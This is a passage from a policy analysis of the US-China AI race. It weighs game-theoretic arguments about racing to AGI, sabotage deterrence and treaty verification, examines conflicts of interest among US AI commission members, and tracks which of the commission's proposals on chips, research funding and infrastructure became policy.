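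*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more elaborate model. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, and the states may start at different levels. The smaller the winner's advantage, the easier it is to sustain a mutual pause. Racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level, because a little extra speed can decide the winner. In some cases the leader would rather pause, but the state behind keeps going in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are still limited but expect them to improve as more people fear losing control of AI.

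*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model in which fear of catastrophe does not prevent a race. A comparison with a nuclear standoff helps explain why. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the resources used in the attack. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The threat of retaliation deters an attack by raising the prize needed to justify it. If D is 1,000 and I is close to zero, the prize must exceed about 1,000 when π is one-half and 9,000 when π is one-tenth.

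In the AGI race, by contrast, the loser cannot retaliate, and it suffers from the leader's mistakes whether or not it raced, so the danger gives it little reason to stay out. But the model assumes that the winner dominates completely, which is equivalent to setting L to 0. Staying out may also make a disaster less likely. In the illustration above, it reduces the risk from 30 percent to 20 percent.

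### The argument that racing defeats itself

A month after the China commission's report, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the usual reasons for racing are reasons not to race. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. It argues that a race would then expose the United States to three dangers.

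One risk is war. If an American project would leave China defenseless, China has a reason to stop it before it succeeds. Better security doesn't solve this problem, because China has a stronger reason to attack if its spies can't steal the research. If they can steal it, China can keep up and the project gains America little. America could avoid this problem only if China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win. But there would be no race if China did not understand, a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and America would have no comfortable lead if China expected to win.

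Another danger is losing control of the AI. Rivals could probably match a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump would also leave less time to learn how to control the new system, and competition would push both governments to spend that time making it more powerful.

The last danger is to American democracy. A system that could defeat China's armed forces would also give the few people controlling it enormous power at home, which they might use to stage a coup. Courts and legislators would have trouble overseeing a project that had to move quickly and in secret.

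The argument is strong against people who think the race is decisive, but weak against developing AI faster for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, saying that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The criticism therefore applies less to the AI commission's proposals for research money and chip plants than to a Manhattan Project.

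Katzke and Futerman are less convincing when they claim that any significant danger would make both states prefer mutual restraint. In the illustration, with L at 0, a state that races alone does better than it would by holding back, despite a 20 percent risk of disaster. But holding back there means developing AGI more carefully, so somebody still wins, whereas Katzke and Futerman mean that nobody builds superintelligence. If each state values the present balance of power at 70, it would rather keep that balance than race alone for an expected 64. It would race only if it expected the other to. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether both governments prefer the world as it is to a gamble on dominance.

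### Schmidt's warning about sabotage

Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that in 2021 said America must win the AI competition with China. Four years later, he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They explicitly rejected the China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project because they thought rivals would sabotage it.

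Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a compound in the desert, full of chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese citizens. China could see it by satellite and would act before America gained a monopoly on power or lost control of its AI. China could start by spying on the project. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the model, or have hackers covertly disrupt its training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and eventually fire missiles at the data center.

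Putting the computers underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center, and the project might cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe it already exists and could delay superintelligence, because no country can expect to complete a bid for dominance without interference. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree on what would provoke an attack, put data centers far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

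The China commission did not propose a desert compound like Los Alamos. Contracts with several companies could spread the program across many sites, which would make it harder to destroy with missiles but perhaps easier for spies to infiltrate.

Schmidt still wanted America to compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends making advanced chips at home, keeping smuggled chips from terrorists and hostile states, and putting more AI into the armed forces. NSCAI had never asked for a monopoly on AGI. The main change was in how Schmidt used the first-mover advantage. In 2021, NSCAI cited it as a reason to act quickly. In 2025, he and his coauthors warned that the advantage might last for years or even indefinitely, and that this prospect could tempt governments to take terrible risks.

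The historical record on sabotage is mixed. In 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German nuclear program, but the Allies were already at war with Germany. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and decided against it. Stalin's spies stole American bomb secrets, but he did not attack the factories that made the bombs.

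It is also unclear whether deterrence by sabotage would stay stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that it could slow both sides. But AI may improve surveillance and computer security, making secret sabotage and cyberattacks much harder. Missile strikes might then be the only credible threat, which would make every dispute over a data center more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war over seemingly harmless work in the other's data centers, but think this could change if an AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

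A nuclear attack is also easier to recognize than a dangerous training run. A government might sabotage an ordinary commercial model by mistake, or act only after a dangerous one had finished training.

### Can governments verify restraint?

People who favor racing often reply that restraint would be foolish because China could cheat. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and argued that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but not to an agreement that both sides can check.

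Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify compliance with a treaty to pause AI development. They write that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But their own plan relies on spies noticing when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to sabotage. If spies can do that, they could also help detect cheating on a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a treaty still needs a threat behind it, but the need for enforcement isn't a reason to avoid trying a pause.

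Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. A state should then expect to do better by cooperating if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is more than one in nine. But the required confidence depends heavily on the payoffs. In the illustration above, it is 40 percent when L is 60 and nearly 80 percent when L is 55, so verification would have to be quite good if losing were only a little worse.

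They also argue that superintelligence would be easier to control by treaty than AI in general. Inspectors can't easily separate military from civilian uses of ordinary AI, and looking closely enough to do so might expose military secrets. A project to build superintelligence would need unusually large data centers, which satellites can find. But companies also build huge data centers for commercial AI, and satellite photographs don't show which model is running inside. Even Horinger's total computing power was hard to estimate from them.

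Atomic tests were much easier to detect than AI training is. On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters. This triggered the detection system's 112th alert, the first without a natural cause. Even then, the US government learned of the Soviet bomb only after it had exploded. Training an AI leaves no radioactive debris, and the most dangerous model might never be tested publicly.

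Checking compliance with a treaty will probably get harder. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that developers might learn to spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A treaty based on counting large data centers might therefore help for some years, but it would need other safeguards before counting stopped working.

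### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner made a more attractive case for racing. In 2024, he argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If America were a year ahead, it could spend six months checking that its AI was under control and still finish first. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

If America will have a rival anyway, it would clearly rather be a year ahead than level. But the plan only works if racing produces a lead that the government can measure and is willing to use up. A visible American crash program might make China speed up too, and both countries would then move faster without widening the gap between them.

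The 1949 intelligence failure shows why measuring the lead matters. Suppose the United States had stopped nuclear weapons work for three years in mid-1948 while it sought international control. By its own best estimate, the pause would have ended two years before the first Soviet test. In fact, the test would have come little more than a year into the pause.

Governments may not want to slow down even when they have a lead. Fear of a German bomb had driven the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left Los Alamos a few months earlier, when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb program. In June, the Franck Report, written by a group of scientists in Chicago, warned that using the bomb could start an arms race and make international control harder. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. It later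 proposed international control of atomic energy, but did not reach an agreement with Moscow before losing its monopoly on the bomb.

Rendall and colleagues make a similar criticism of Aschenbrenner. They argue that he assumes the American government will care about safety, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have goals compatible with human ones. They also doubt that America could intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost, and point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. A different administration might resolve the objection about safety, but not the others.

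One proposal is for the United States and China to work together on safety research even if they can't agree on anything else. This would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it, and neither government would have to verify that the other had paused development. But research on making AI follow instructions also makes it more useful, including to armies, so each side would be tempted to keep its best results to itself.

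## Who wrote the reports, and did they stand to gain?

When a commission asks for billions of dollars, it makes sense to check who would receive the money. Several members of the AI commission worked for companies that sell AI or computing power to the government, and its chair, Eric Schmidt, had invested in many others. The China commission had fewer such ties, although Jacob Helberg, who publicly defended its AGI proposal, was advising the chief executive of a defense software company. It is much harder to show that these interests influenced what the commissions wrote than to document them.

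### The AI commissioners and their employers

An appendix to the final report, NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, gives the members' jobs and some of their board seats.

| Member | Position while serving | Possible stake in federal AI spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Co-founder of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture | Investments in AI and defense companies |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Owner of TeamWork, a consultancy | Advice on defense strategy and budgets |
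| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Cloud computing and databases |
| Andrew Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Cloud computing and AI software |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Cloud computing and AI software |
| Gilman Louie | Partner at Alsop Louie Partners | Venture capital for young technology companies |
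| Christopher Darby | Chief executive of In-Q-Tel | Investment in startups on behalf of US intelligence agencies |
| Katharina McFarland | Chair of an Army research board at the National Academies | Director of SAIC and adviser to Raytheon, both defense contractors |
| William Mark | Head of computing research at SRI International | AI research, licenses and spinoff companies |
| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive of the Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Research grants |
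| Steve Chien | AI researcher at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Research funding |
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET at Georgetown University | Little direct stake |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University | Research and teaching grants |
| Mignon Clyburn | Head of MLC Strategies and former communications regulator | Little direct stake |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing, which developers need to train and run AI. The commission wanted non-defense AI research funding to reach $32 billion a year and the military to build shared digital infrastructure, so all four companies could expect more business. Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, later warned that the money in a Senate plan that also called for $32 billion could give the companies that own AI infrastructure even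 more power.

In December 2022, the Pentagon gave these same four companies places on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. They were the obvious bidders whether or not their executives had advised Congress, though the award looks bad given the commission's membership. They were also rivals, and Amazon had sued over an earlier Pentagon cloud contract that Microsoft won. Each would have welcomed a bigger market but not a report that favored one of the others.

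According to VentureBeat, Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 of the final report, on the military's digital foundations and federal support for AI research, because of perceived conflicts of interest. VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Jassy or Catz, whose companies sell much the same services. At the meeting that approved the report, Jassy said there was "meaningful urgency" to act. Abstaining at the end is a weak safeguard if a member has already helped to shape the chapter.

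### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, when the commission announced its members in January 2019, as C4ISRNET reported. He left that post in 2020. His biography in the final report covers Google, his philanthropy and his podcast but none of his investments, although the same appendix lists outside board seats for Louie and McFarland.

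Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, which Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) called a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the secretary of defense. Her letter relied mainly on reporting by CNBC and Protocol. Two of the companies won Pentagon business while Schmidt chaired the commission. Duality Technologies, an encryption company, received a $14.5 million contract, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military, was one of several companies the Air Force picked that could receive future orders worth up to $950 million for a battlefield data system. Neither source shows that Schmidt influenced either award.

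Commissioners counted as special government employees, a category for temporary advisers. According to Warren, the Pentagon requires such advisers to report their finances and sign a statement withdrawing from any "particular matter" that could affect them. Breaking the conflict-of-interest law can mean up to five years in prison. A "particular matter" includes a contract for one company, but generally not a broad policy such as doubling research funding for a whole field. So Schmidt could probably recommend billions of dollars for AI while owning shares in AI companies without breaking the law.

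The rules also required him to inform the government but not the public. His disclosure form ran to 38 pages, and the government withheld all of it from people who requested the commission's records, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022). A spokesperson for Schmidt said that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". That may well be true, but nobody outside the government could check what he owned against what he recommended. Warren asked the Pentagon whether it had given any commissioner a waiver or told anyone to sell investments. She also wanted a law requiring agencies to publish advisers' recusals.

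In 2019, Schmidt's family foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that passes money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment company with many AI holdings, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*. Hillhouse had backed a facial recognition company whose technology Chinese police use. In 2021, the commission's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" in its discussion of how to promote AI that fits democratic values.

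The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, presents this investment as hypocrisy. But the investment also complicates the theory that Schmidt exaggerated the Chinese threat to make money, because American pressure on Chinese AI companies could have reduced its value. The amount is too small relative to Schmidt's fortune, which Forbes put at $39.2 billion in July 2026, to be strong evidence either way.

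The same investigation found a more direct problem. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures asked the commission's research staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director replied that they would be "happy to help out". Special government employees are not allowed to have staff do personal work for them on official time, so this may have broken the rules. But the episode is little help in judging the report. At one meeting on that trip, Schmidt told Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, that America should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. The commission had taken roughly the same position in its interim report two weeks earlier.

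### The lawsuit over records and meetings

The commission worked almost entirely in private for its first year. By January 2020 it had held dozens of meetings, five of them with the full commission, and received more than 100 briefings, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). In February and September 2019, EPIC had asked for records and access to meetings. When it got neither, it sued the commission, Schmidt and the Pentagon on September 27.

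EPIC relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's existing records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires official advisory panels to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers while they work. In October, Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate access, but in December he ruled that the commission was an agency and had to answer records requests.

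The government then argued that a body subject to the first law could not also be subject to the second. McFadden rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), reasoning that one law is retrospective and the other prospective. He ordered the commission to open its meetings. By then, the commission had already changed its stated goal to winning, in closed meetings. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

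NSCAI says it released more than 2,500 pages in response to all the requests it received, and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. EPIC obtained meeting materials, memos, a draft report and emails from Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt. One internal paper called the consequences of Chinese surveillance "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. Another document, a presentation by an outside group, framed American AI policy as direct competition with China and argued that the United States was slow to adopt the technology.

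### Did their interests change the report?

Showing that a commissioner's interests influenced the text would take evidence such as an email in which an executive asks for a passage that would help their company, followed by a draft containing it. EPIC describes no such email in its account of the released records, though it had a strong reason to publicize one.

An exchange about a footnote in the 2019 interim report comes close to showing self-interest. The footnote sharply criticizes the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. The law restricts how companies such as Google and Microsoft use personal data, so they had a reason to want American officials to dislike it. But the commission blacked out the names of the people in the exchange, who could have been technology executives defending their business or two staff members checking a citation.

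The claim about first-mover advantages was added late and is even harder to trace. NSCAI scheduled one hour for the public meeting that approved the report, including opening remarks and the vote, which left little time to discuss individual sentences. A cloud company would benefit from a sense of urgency, but so would an academic who wanted research grants or an official who sincerely feared China.

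EPIC has a better case about what the commission left out. EPIC had asked for binding limits on AI, but the commissioners proposed impact assessments, audits and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. Companies that sell AI would usually prefer these measures to immediate limits. Schmidt said in December 2021 that governments should wait "until something bad happens" before regulating. But national security officials often resist binding limits on their own tools even when they have no financial reason to.

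The commissioners had good answers to some of these criticisms. A few companies held much of the knowledge of advanced AI, and a commission without their people might have made worse recommendations. Excluding everyone who could gain from AI spending would also have excluded most university researchers. Republican committee leaders chose six of the commissioners, Democratic committee leaders chose six and the Trump administration chose three, and the commissioners agreed on the report. Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* also says that the commission consulted hundreds of people from government, universities, business and civil society, and that nearly all of them saw an urgent need to invest more in AI.

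Agreement between the parties protects against partisan bias, but it doesn't help much if both parties share an assumption or if the experts they consult would all benefit from the same spending. CNAS and CSET both praised the commission, but neither was fully independent of it. Work had been chief executive of CNAS and was still there when he joined the commission, and Matheny was CSET's founding director.

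The commissioners' interests don't make the commission's claims false. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* reports that Schmidt's family foundation held shares in several chip companies, but America did depend on Taiwan for advanced chips. Those interests are a better reason to doubt claims that rest mainly on the commissioners' authority, most clearly the claim about first-mover advantages.

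### Helberg and the China commission

In 2024, Helberg was an adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Palantir mostly helps customers use AI models that other companies build, so it might have gained if those models improved. It might also have won a contract under the AGI proposal, but its interest was less direct than that of a company trying to build AGI.

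The proposal was also Michael Kuiken's idea, and he had been Senator Chuck Schumer's national security adviser, not an AI company executive. Helberg's job is a reason to examine what he said about China, but it does little to explain why the commission made the recommendation.

The month after the report came out, Donald Trump chose Helberg, one of the proposal's main defenders, to be under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment. The Senate confirmed him in October 2025. In December 2025 he launched Pax Silica, an American-led effort with friendly countries to secure supply chains for chips and AI. That effort is much closer to the AI commission's plans for working with allies than to a Manhattan Project.

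### From the commission to the Special Competitive Studies Project

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2021, days after the AI commission closed. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became head of SCSP. The commission's chief of staff and director of operations also took senior positions, and SCSP hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff in all, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Work joined the board, as did Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission, according to NSCAI.

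SCSP is part of the Schmidt family's private foundation, and Schmidt was still its chair and main funder in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The commission answered to Congress and, after the court's ruling, had to open its meetings. SCSP, as a private organization, has neither obligation. It also has no end date, so it could keep funding staff to work on the commissioners' ideas after their official mandate ended. An organization that exists to help America win a technology competition has a reason to keep warning about the competitor, but people who sincerely believed the warnings would have set up much the same organization.

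Other members and staff went into government. Matheny became a White House adviser on technology and national security in 2021 and head of RAND in 2022. Horvitz joined the president's council of science advisers. Seth Center, a senior adviser to the commission, later became a deputy envoy for emerging technology at the State Department. These appointments put people who knew the commission's proposals in a position to act on them, though officials might also have hired them for the expertise that got them onto the commission.

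Chris McGuire's case shows how closely these groups overlapped. He worked for the commission before moving to the White House science office. On August 4, 2021, while the commission still existed, he met Louie, who was about to become president of America's Frontier Fund. Schmidt's associates were setting up this nonprofit venture fund, which hoped to win government contracts. The fund said it had simply consulted relevant experts before its launch. In 2023, it also said it had neither sought nor received money from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production.

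### Was it another missile gap?

SCSP modeled itself on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger directed in the 1950s. Bajraktari said Schmidt and Kissinger liked the older project's "focus on a competitor". In January 1958, that project called for a large increase in military spending to keep up with the Soviet Union.

A secret government panel had given President Eisenhower similar advice two months earlier. He had asked it to study civil defense, but its members, led at first by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, widened the study to cover the whole nuclear balance. The Gaither report warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to destroy most of America's bombers with long-range missiles. It proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Robert Sprague, who took over when Gaither fell ill, ran an electronics company.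 Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, helped write the text.

Eisenhower doubted the danger and rejected most of the spending, including the shelters. But the report leaked and fed the "missile gap" scare, which John F. Kennedy used in his 1960 campaign. Satellite photographs helped to end the scare in 1961.

The Nation accused the AI commission of reviving such Cold War claims with China as the new rival. In both cases, outside experts, some with business interests in the field, warned that a rival might soon overtake the United States and asked for a lot of money.

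But the Gaither panel was guessing how many missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon have, because that number was secret. The AI commission relied mostly on public evidence, such as research papers and company results, and said that America was still ahead. China's progress turned out to be real. And because the commission published its report, critics could challenge it immediately.

The missile gap is closer to Helberg's claim that China is racing to AGI, because a government can hide its intentions as easily as the Soviet Union could hide its missiles. But unlike the people who warned of a missile gap, the China commission did not claim that the rival country was ahead.

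The missile gap was also easier to disprove than the claim that a race to AGI would be decisive. Once analysts had good photographs, they could count the launch sites. They can't check the AGI claim that way, so a mistaken belief in it could last much longer.

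## Which of the AI commission's proposals became policy?

Congress and two administrations adopted many of the AI commission's minor proposals for the Pentagon and versions of its main proposals on chips. They did not provide the research money it wanted, create the White House council it proposed or enact its immigration reform. Most of the major proposals they adopted had powerful supporters before the commission published its final report in March 2021.

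### The count of 19

People usually measure the commission's success by the 19 recommendations that Congress put into the NDAA for fiscal 2021. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (WIRED, 2021) reported that number, and Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, gave it to the AI newsletter The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). ExecutiveGov (2021) reported "over 19". All of these figures come from the commission. The Batch also cited WIRED as saying that the recommendations had entered more than 190 laws in 2021, but that number does not appear in the WIRED article.

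The commission seems to have counted a recommendation as adopted once the act contained a provision based on it, even if nobody had yet funded it or carried it out. It also counted small and large changes equally. One of the 19 was for the Pentagon to use an existing exchange program to bring in AI experts from technology companies. Another was for the director of the Joint AI Center, which worked on bringing AI into the armed forces, to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The commission's July 2020 memorandum alone proposed 35 actions for Congress and the executive branch, so the 19 were probably less than half of its requests up to then.

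The commission probably caused these small changes, since it supplied draft text and few other people were campaigning over whom the Joint AI Center's director reported to. Even its critics thought it was influential. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that it had been "writing policy and legislation from the sidelines". It also had supporters in Congress, which named the act after Mac Thornberry, the congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission.

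It is harder to tell how much the commission influenced the defense acts for fiscal 2020 and 2022 than the one for fiscal 2021. The fiscal 2020 act became law in December 2019, three months before the commission published its first quarterly recommendations, so Congress had little to adopt. For fiscal 2022, Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, who said they had led the effort to create the commission (MeriTalk), offered 11 amendments based on its recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee passed them by voice vote, according to Langevin's statement on Vote Smart. That vote came before the House and Senate had negotiated a final text, so it doesn't show how many of the amendments became law.

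Some provisions of the final act required very little. One directed the Pentagon to study whether to run a pilot program for sharing data to train AI, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Another required the secretary of defense to report to Congress every year on the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon (ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). The reporting requirement was a real gain, since commissions usually can't make anyone reply to them, but a department can discuss a recommendation every year without following it.

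The proposals that the executive branch adopted are even harder to count. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress in June 2019 that it planned to create such a bureau, before the commission had recommended anything.

Adopted measures don't always last. On the yearly scorecard for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 35 percent of its 82 recommendations were rated fully implemented in 2025, down from 48 percent a year earlier, MeriTalk reported. The AI commission seems to have no similar public scorecard, but one of its 19 successes hasn't lasted either. The Pentagon folded the Joint AI Center into a new office in 2022, and in August 2025 it put that office under its research chief instead of the deputy secretary.

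### Chip factories

The closest match between the commission's proposals and government policy was in funding for chip manufacturing. In their opening letter, Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving American chip manufacturing might take $35 billion of federal money. In August 2022, Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had committed $30.7 billion in awards and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

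But the policy predates the final report. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced the CHIPS for America Act on June 10, 2020, nine months before the report came out. Senator Mark Warner's office (2020) said the bill would bring chipmaking back to the United States, secure the supply chain, create jobs and protect national security. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Innovation* (2020) endorsed the bill the same day as an answer to other governments' subsidies. By July, the Senate had added a version of it to the defense bill, according to Breaking Defense (2020).

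That bill became part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which authorized the subsidies without funding them. The commission's final report came out after that, 17 months before Congress appropriated the money. The unanimous bipartisan report may have helped secure the funding, but a worldwide chip shortage that was shutting down car factories helped too.

NSCAI (2020) had already recommended measures on AI hardware in March 2020, three months before the senators introduced their bill. Still, the sponsors had their own reasons for supporting it. In *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026), published by his office, Senator John Cornyn said the investment the law had brought to Texas mattered most to him. A senator can vote for factories in his own state without having a view on who will win at AI. Congress would probably have passed some version of the law without the commission.

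### Controls on chipmaking equipment

The commission wanted the United States and its allies to coordinate export controls on the machines that make advanced chips, and the policy that followed was very close to this. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands, where some of the most important equipment makers are based, tightened their own rules.

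This policy, too, had started earlier. *U.S. Chip Revival Gains Traction* (Leopold, 2020) reported in June 2020 that the Trump administration was trying to keep American chipmaking equipment out of China. The administration had also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines.

The commission may have had more influence through its people than through its report. Commissioner Jason Matheny held several senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Chris McGuire, a member of the commission's staff, also went to the White House science office. Matheny left four months before the chip controls came out, but officials had presumably already been working on them. CSET, which he had founded, had been studying such controls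 too, so if he did help shape the rules, he might have done so even if he had never served on the commission.

The goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips was official policy only briefly before the Biden administration adopted a more ambitious one. In September 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that a lead of "a couple of generations" was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in the most important chips. By late 2025, TSMC was starting mass production of 2-nanometer chips, roughly two generations beyond the best that China's leading chipmaker could produce. The original goal had more or less been met, but mainly by a company in Taiwan, and the commission had also wanted to reduce America's dependence on Taiwan.

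### Research money

The commission wanted federal spending on non-defense AI research to double every year, from about $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The table compares these targets with figures from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. The 2023 figure is from NITRD's website. The later figures are sums of the agency figures in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), excluding the Pentagon's.

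| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Federal spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimated) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (requested) |

Accounting problems could not explain a gap this large. Agencies don't report AI spending in a standard way, as NSCAI's successor organization, SCSP, complained (SCSP 2024), but SCSP still put the total at roughly $3 billion and called for large increases.

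The target came back in May 2024, when four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a plan for AI legislation. The Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible, and credited the figure to the commission. Some news coverage made the plan sound much smaller. The Associated Press story by Jalonick (2024), *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, described the $32 billion as a total over three years, not an annual amount.

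The document clearly shows the commission's influence. Three years after the final report, Schumer, the most powerful member of the Senate, was using the commission's spending figure and crediting the commission for it. The senators also suggested emergency appropriations, which would avoid the usual spending limits, as Congress had done for chips (AIP). But Schumer left the legislation to the committees, telling reporters that they would have to act if anything was going to happen (FedScoop). Congress never came close to providing the money, and Schumer's party lost control of the Senate that November.

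The Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed cuts to research funding instead. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the request would keep AI research at the National Science Foundation at its current level while cutting most other science there. NITRD's later figures, which include AI work within other fields, show a cut to AI as well, from $890 million to $517 million. NITRD notes that requests are often lower than final spending, and Congress gave the research agencies more than the president had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. But Congress would have needed to provide about fifteen times the AI request to reach the commission's target.

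The administration's budget request for 2027 included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers but would cut non-defense research overall by 10 percent (Buntz 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). So the administration was willing to pay for some AI projects, but not for the broad increase in research the commission had wanted.

Missing the target may have done less harm than its supporters feared. SCSP explains that the $32 billion matched federal spending on biomedical research. That figure doesn't measure how much money AI research needed. Companies have also greatly increased their AI spending since 2021, though they have less reason to pay for research that won't lead to a product. The commission's smaller research proposals did badly too. It wanted to triple the number of National AI Research Institutes, which are university-based centers led by the National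 Science Foundation, but federal money for the institutes fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024.

### Shared computers for researchers

Most universities can't afford the computers that AI companies use. The commission proposed a National AI Research Infrastructure that would give researchers cloud computing, data and places to test their systems. In the fiscal 2021 NDAA, Congress had already set up a task force to design a shared research resource. In January 2023, the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years.

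The National Science Foundation started a pilot version a year later, with computing power contributed by companies and other agencies. The CREATE AI Act would have made the resource permanent, and Schumer's group endorsed it, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). But that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill, so its supporters had to reintroduce it.

The pilot gives some researchers access to computers they would not otherwise have, so this proposal did better than the one for $32 billion. The commission shares the credit with Stanford researchers who called for a national research cloud in 2020, and with Senator Martin Heinrich, who worked on the task force bill and later sponsored the CREATE AI Act.

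### The council and the green cards

The commission thought nobody in the White House was in charge of technology competition. The National Security Council dealt with security, the National Economic Council with the economy and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) with research, and the commission worried that none of them would handle issues that spanned these areas. It proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, which the vice president would chair and a new assistant to the president would run day to day. The council would settle disputes and write a national technology strategy.

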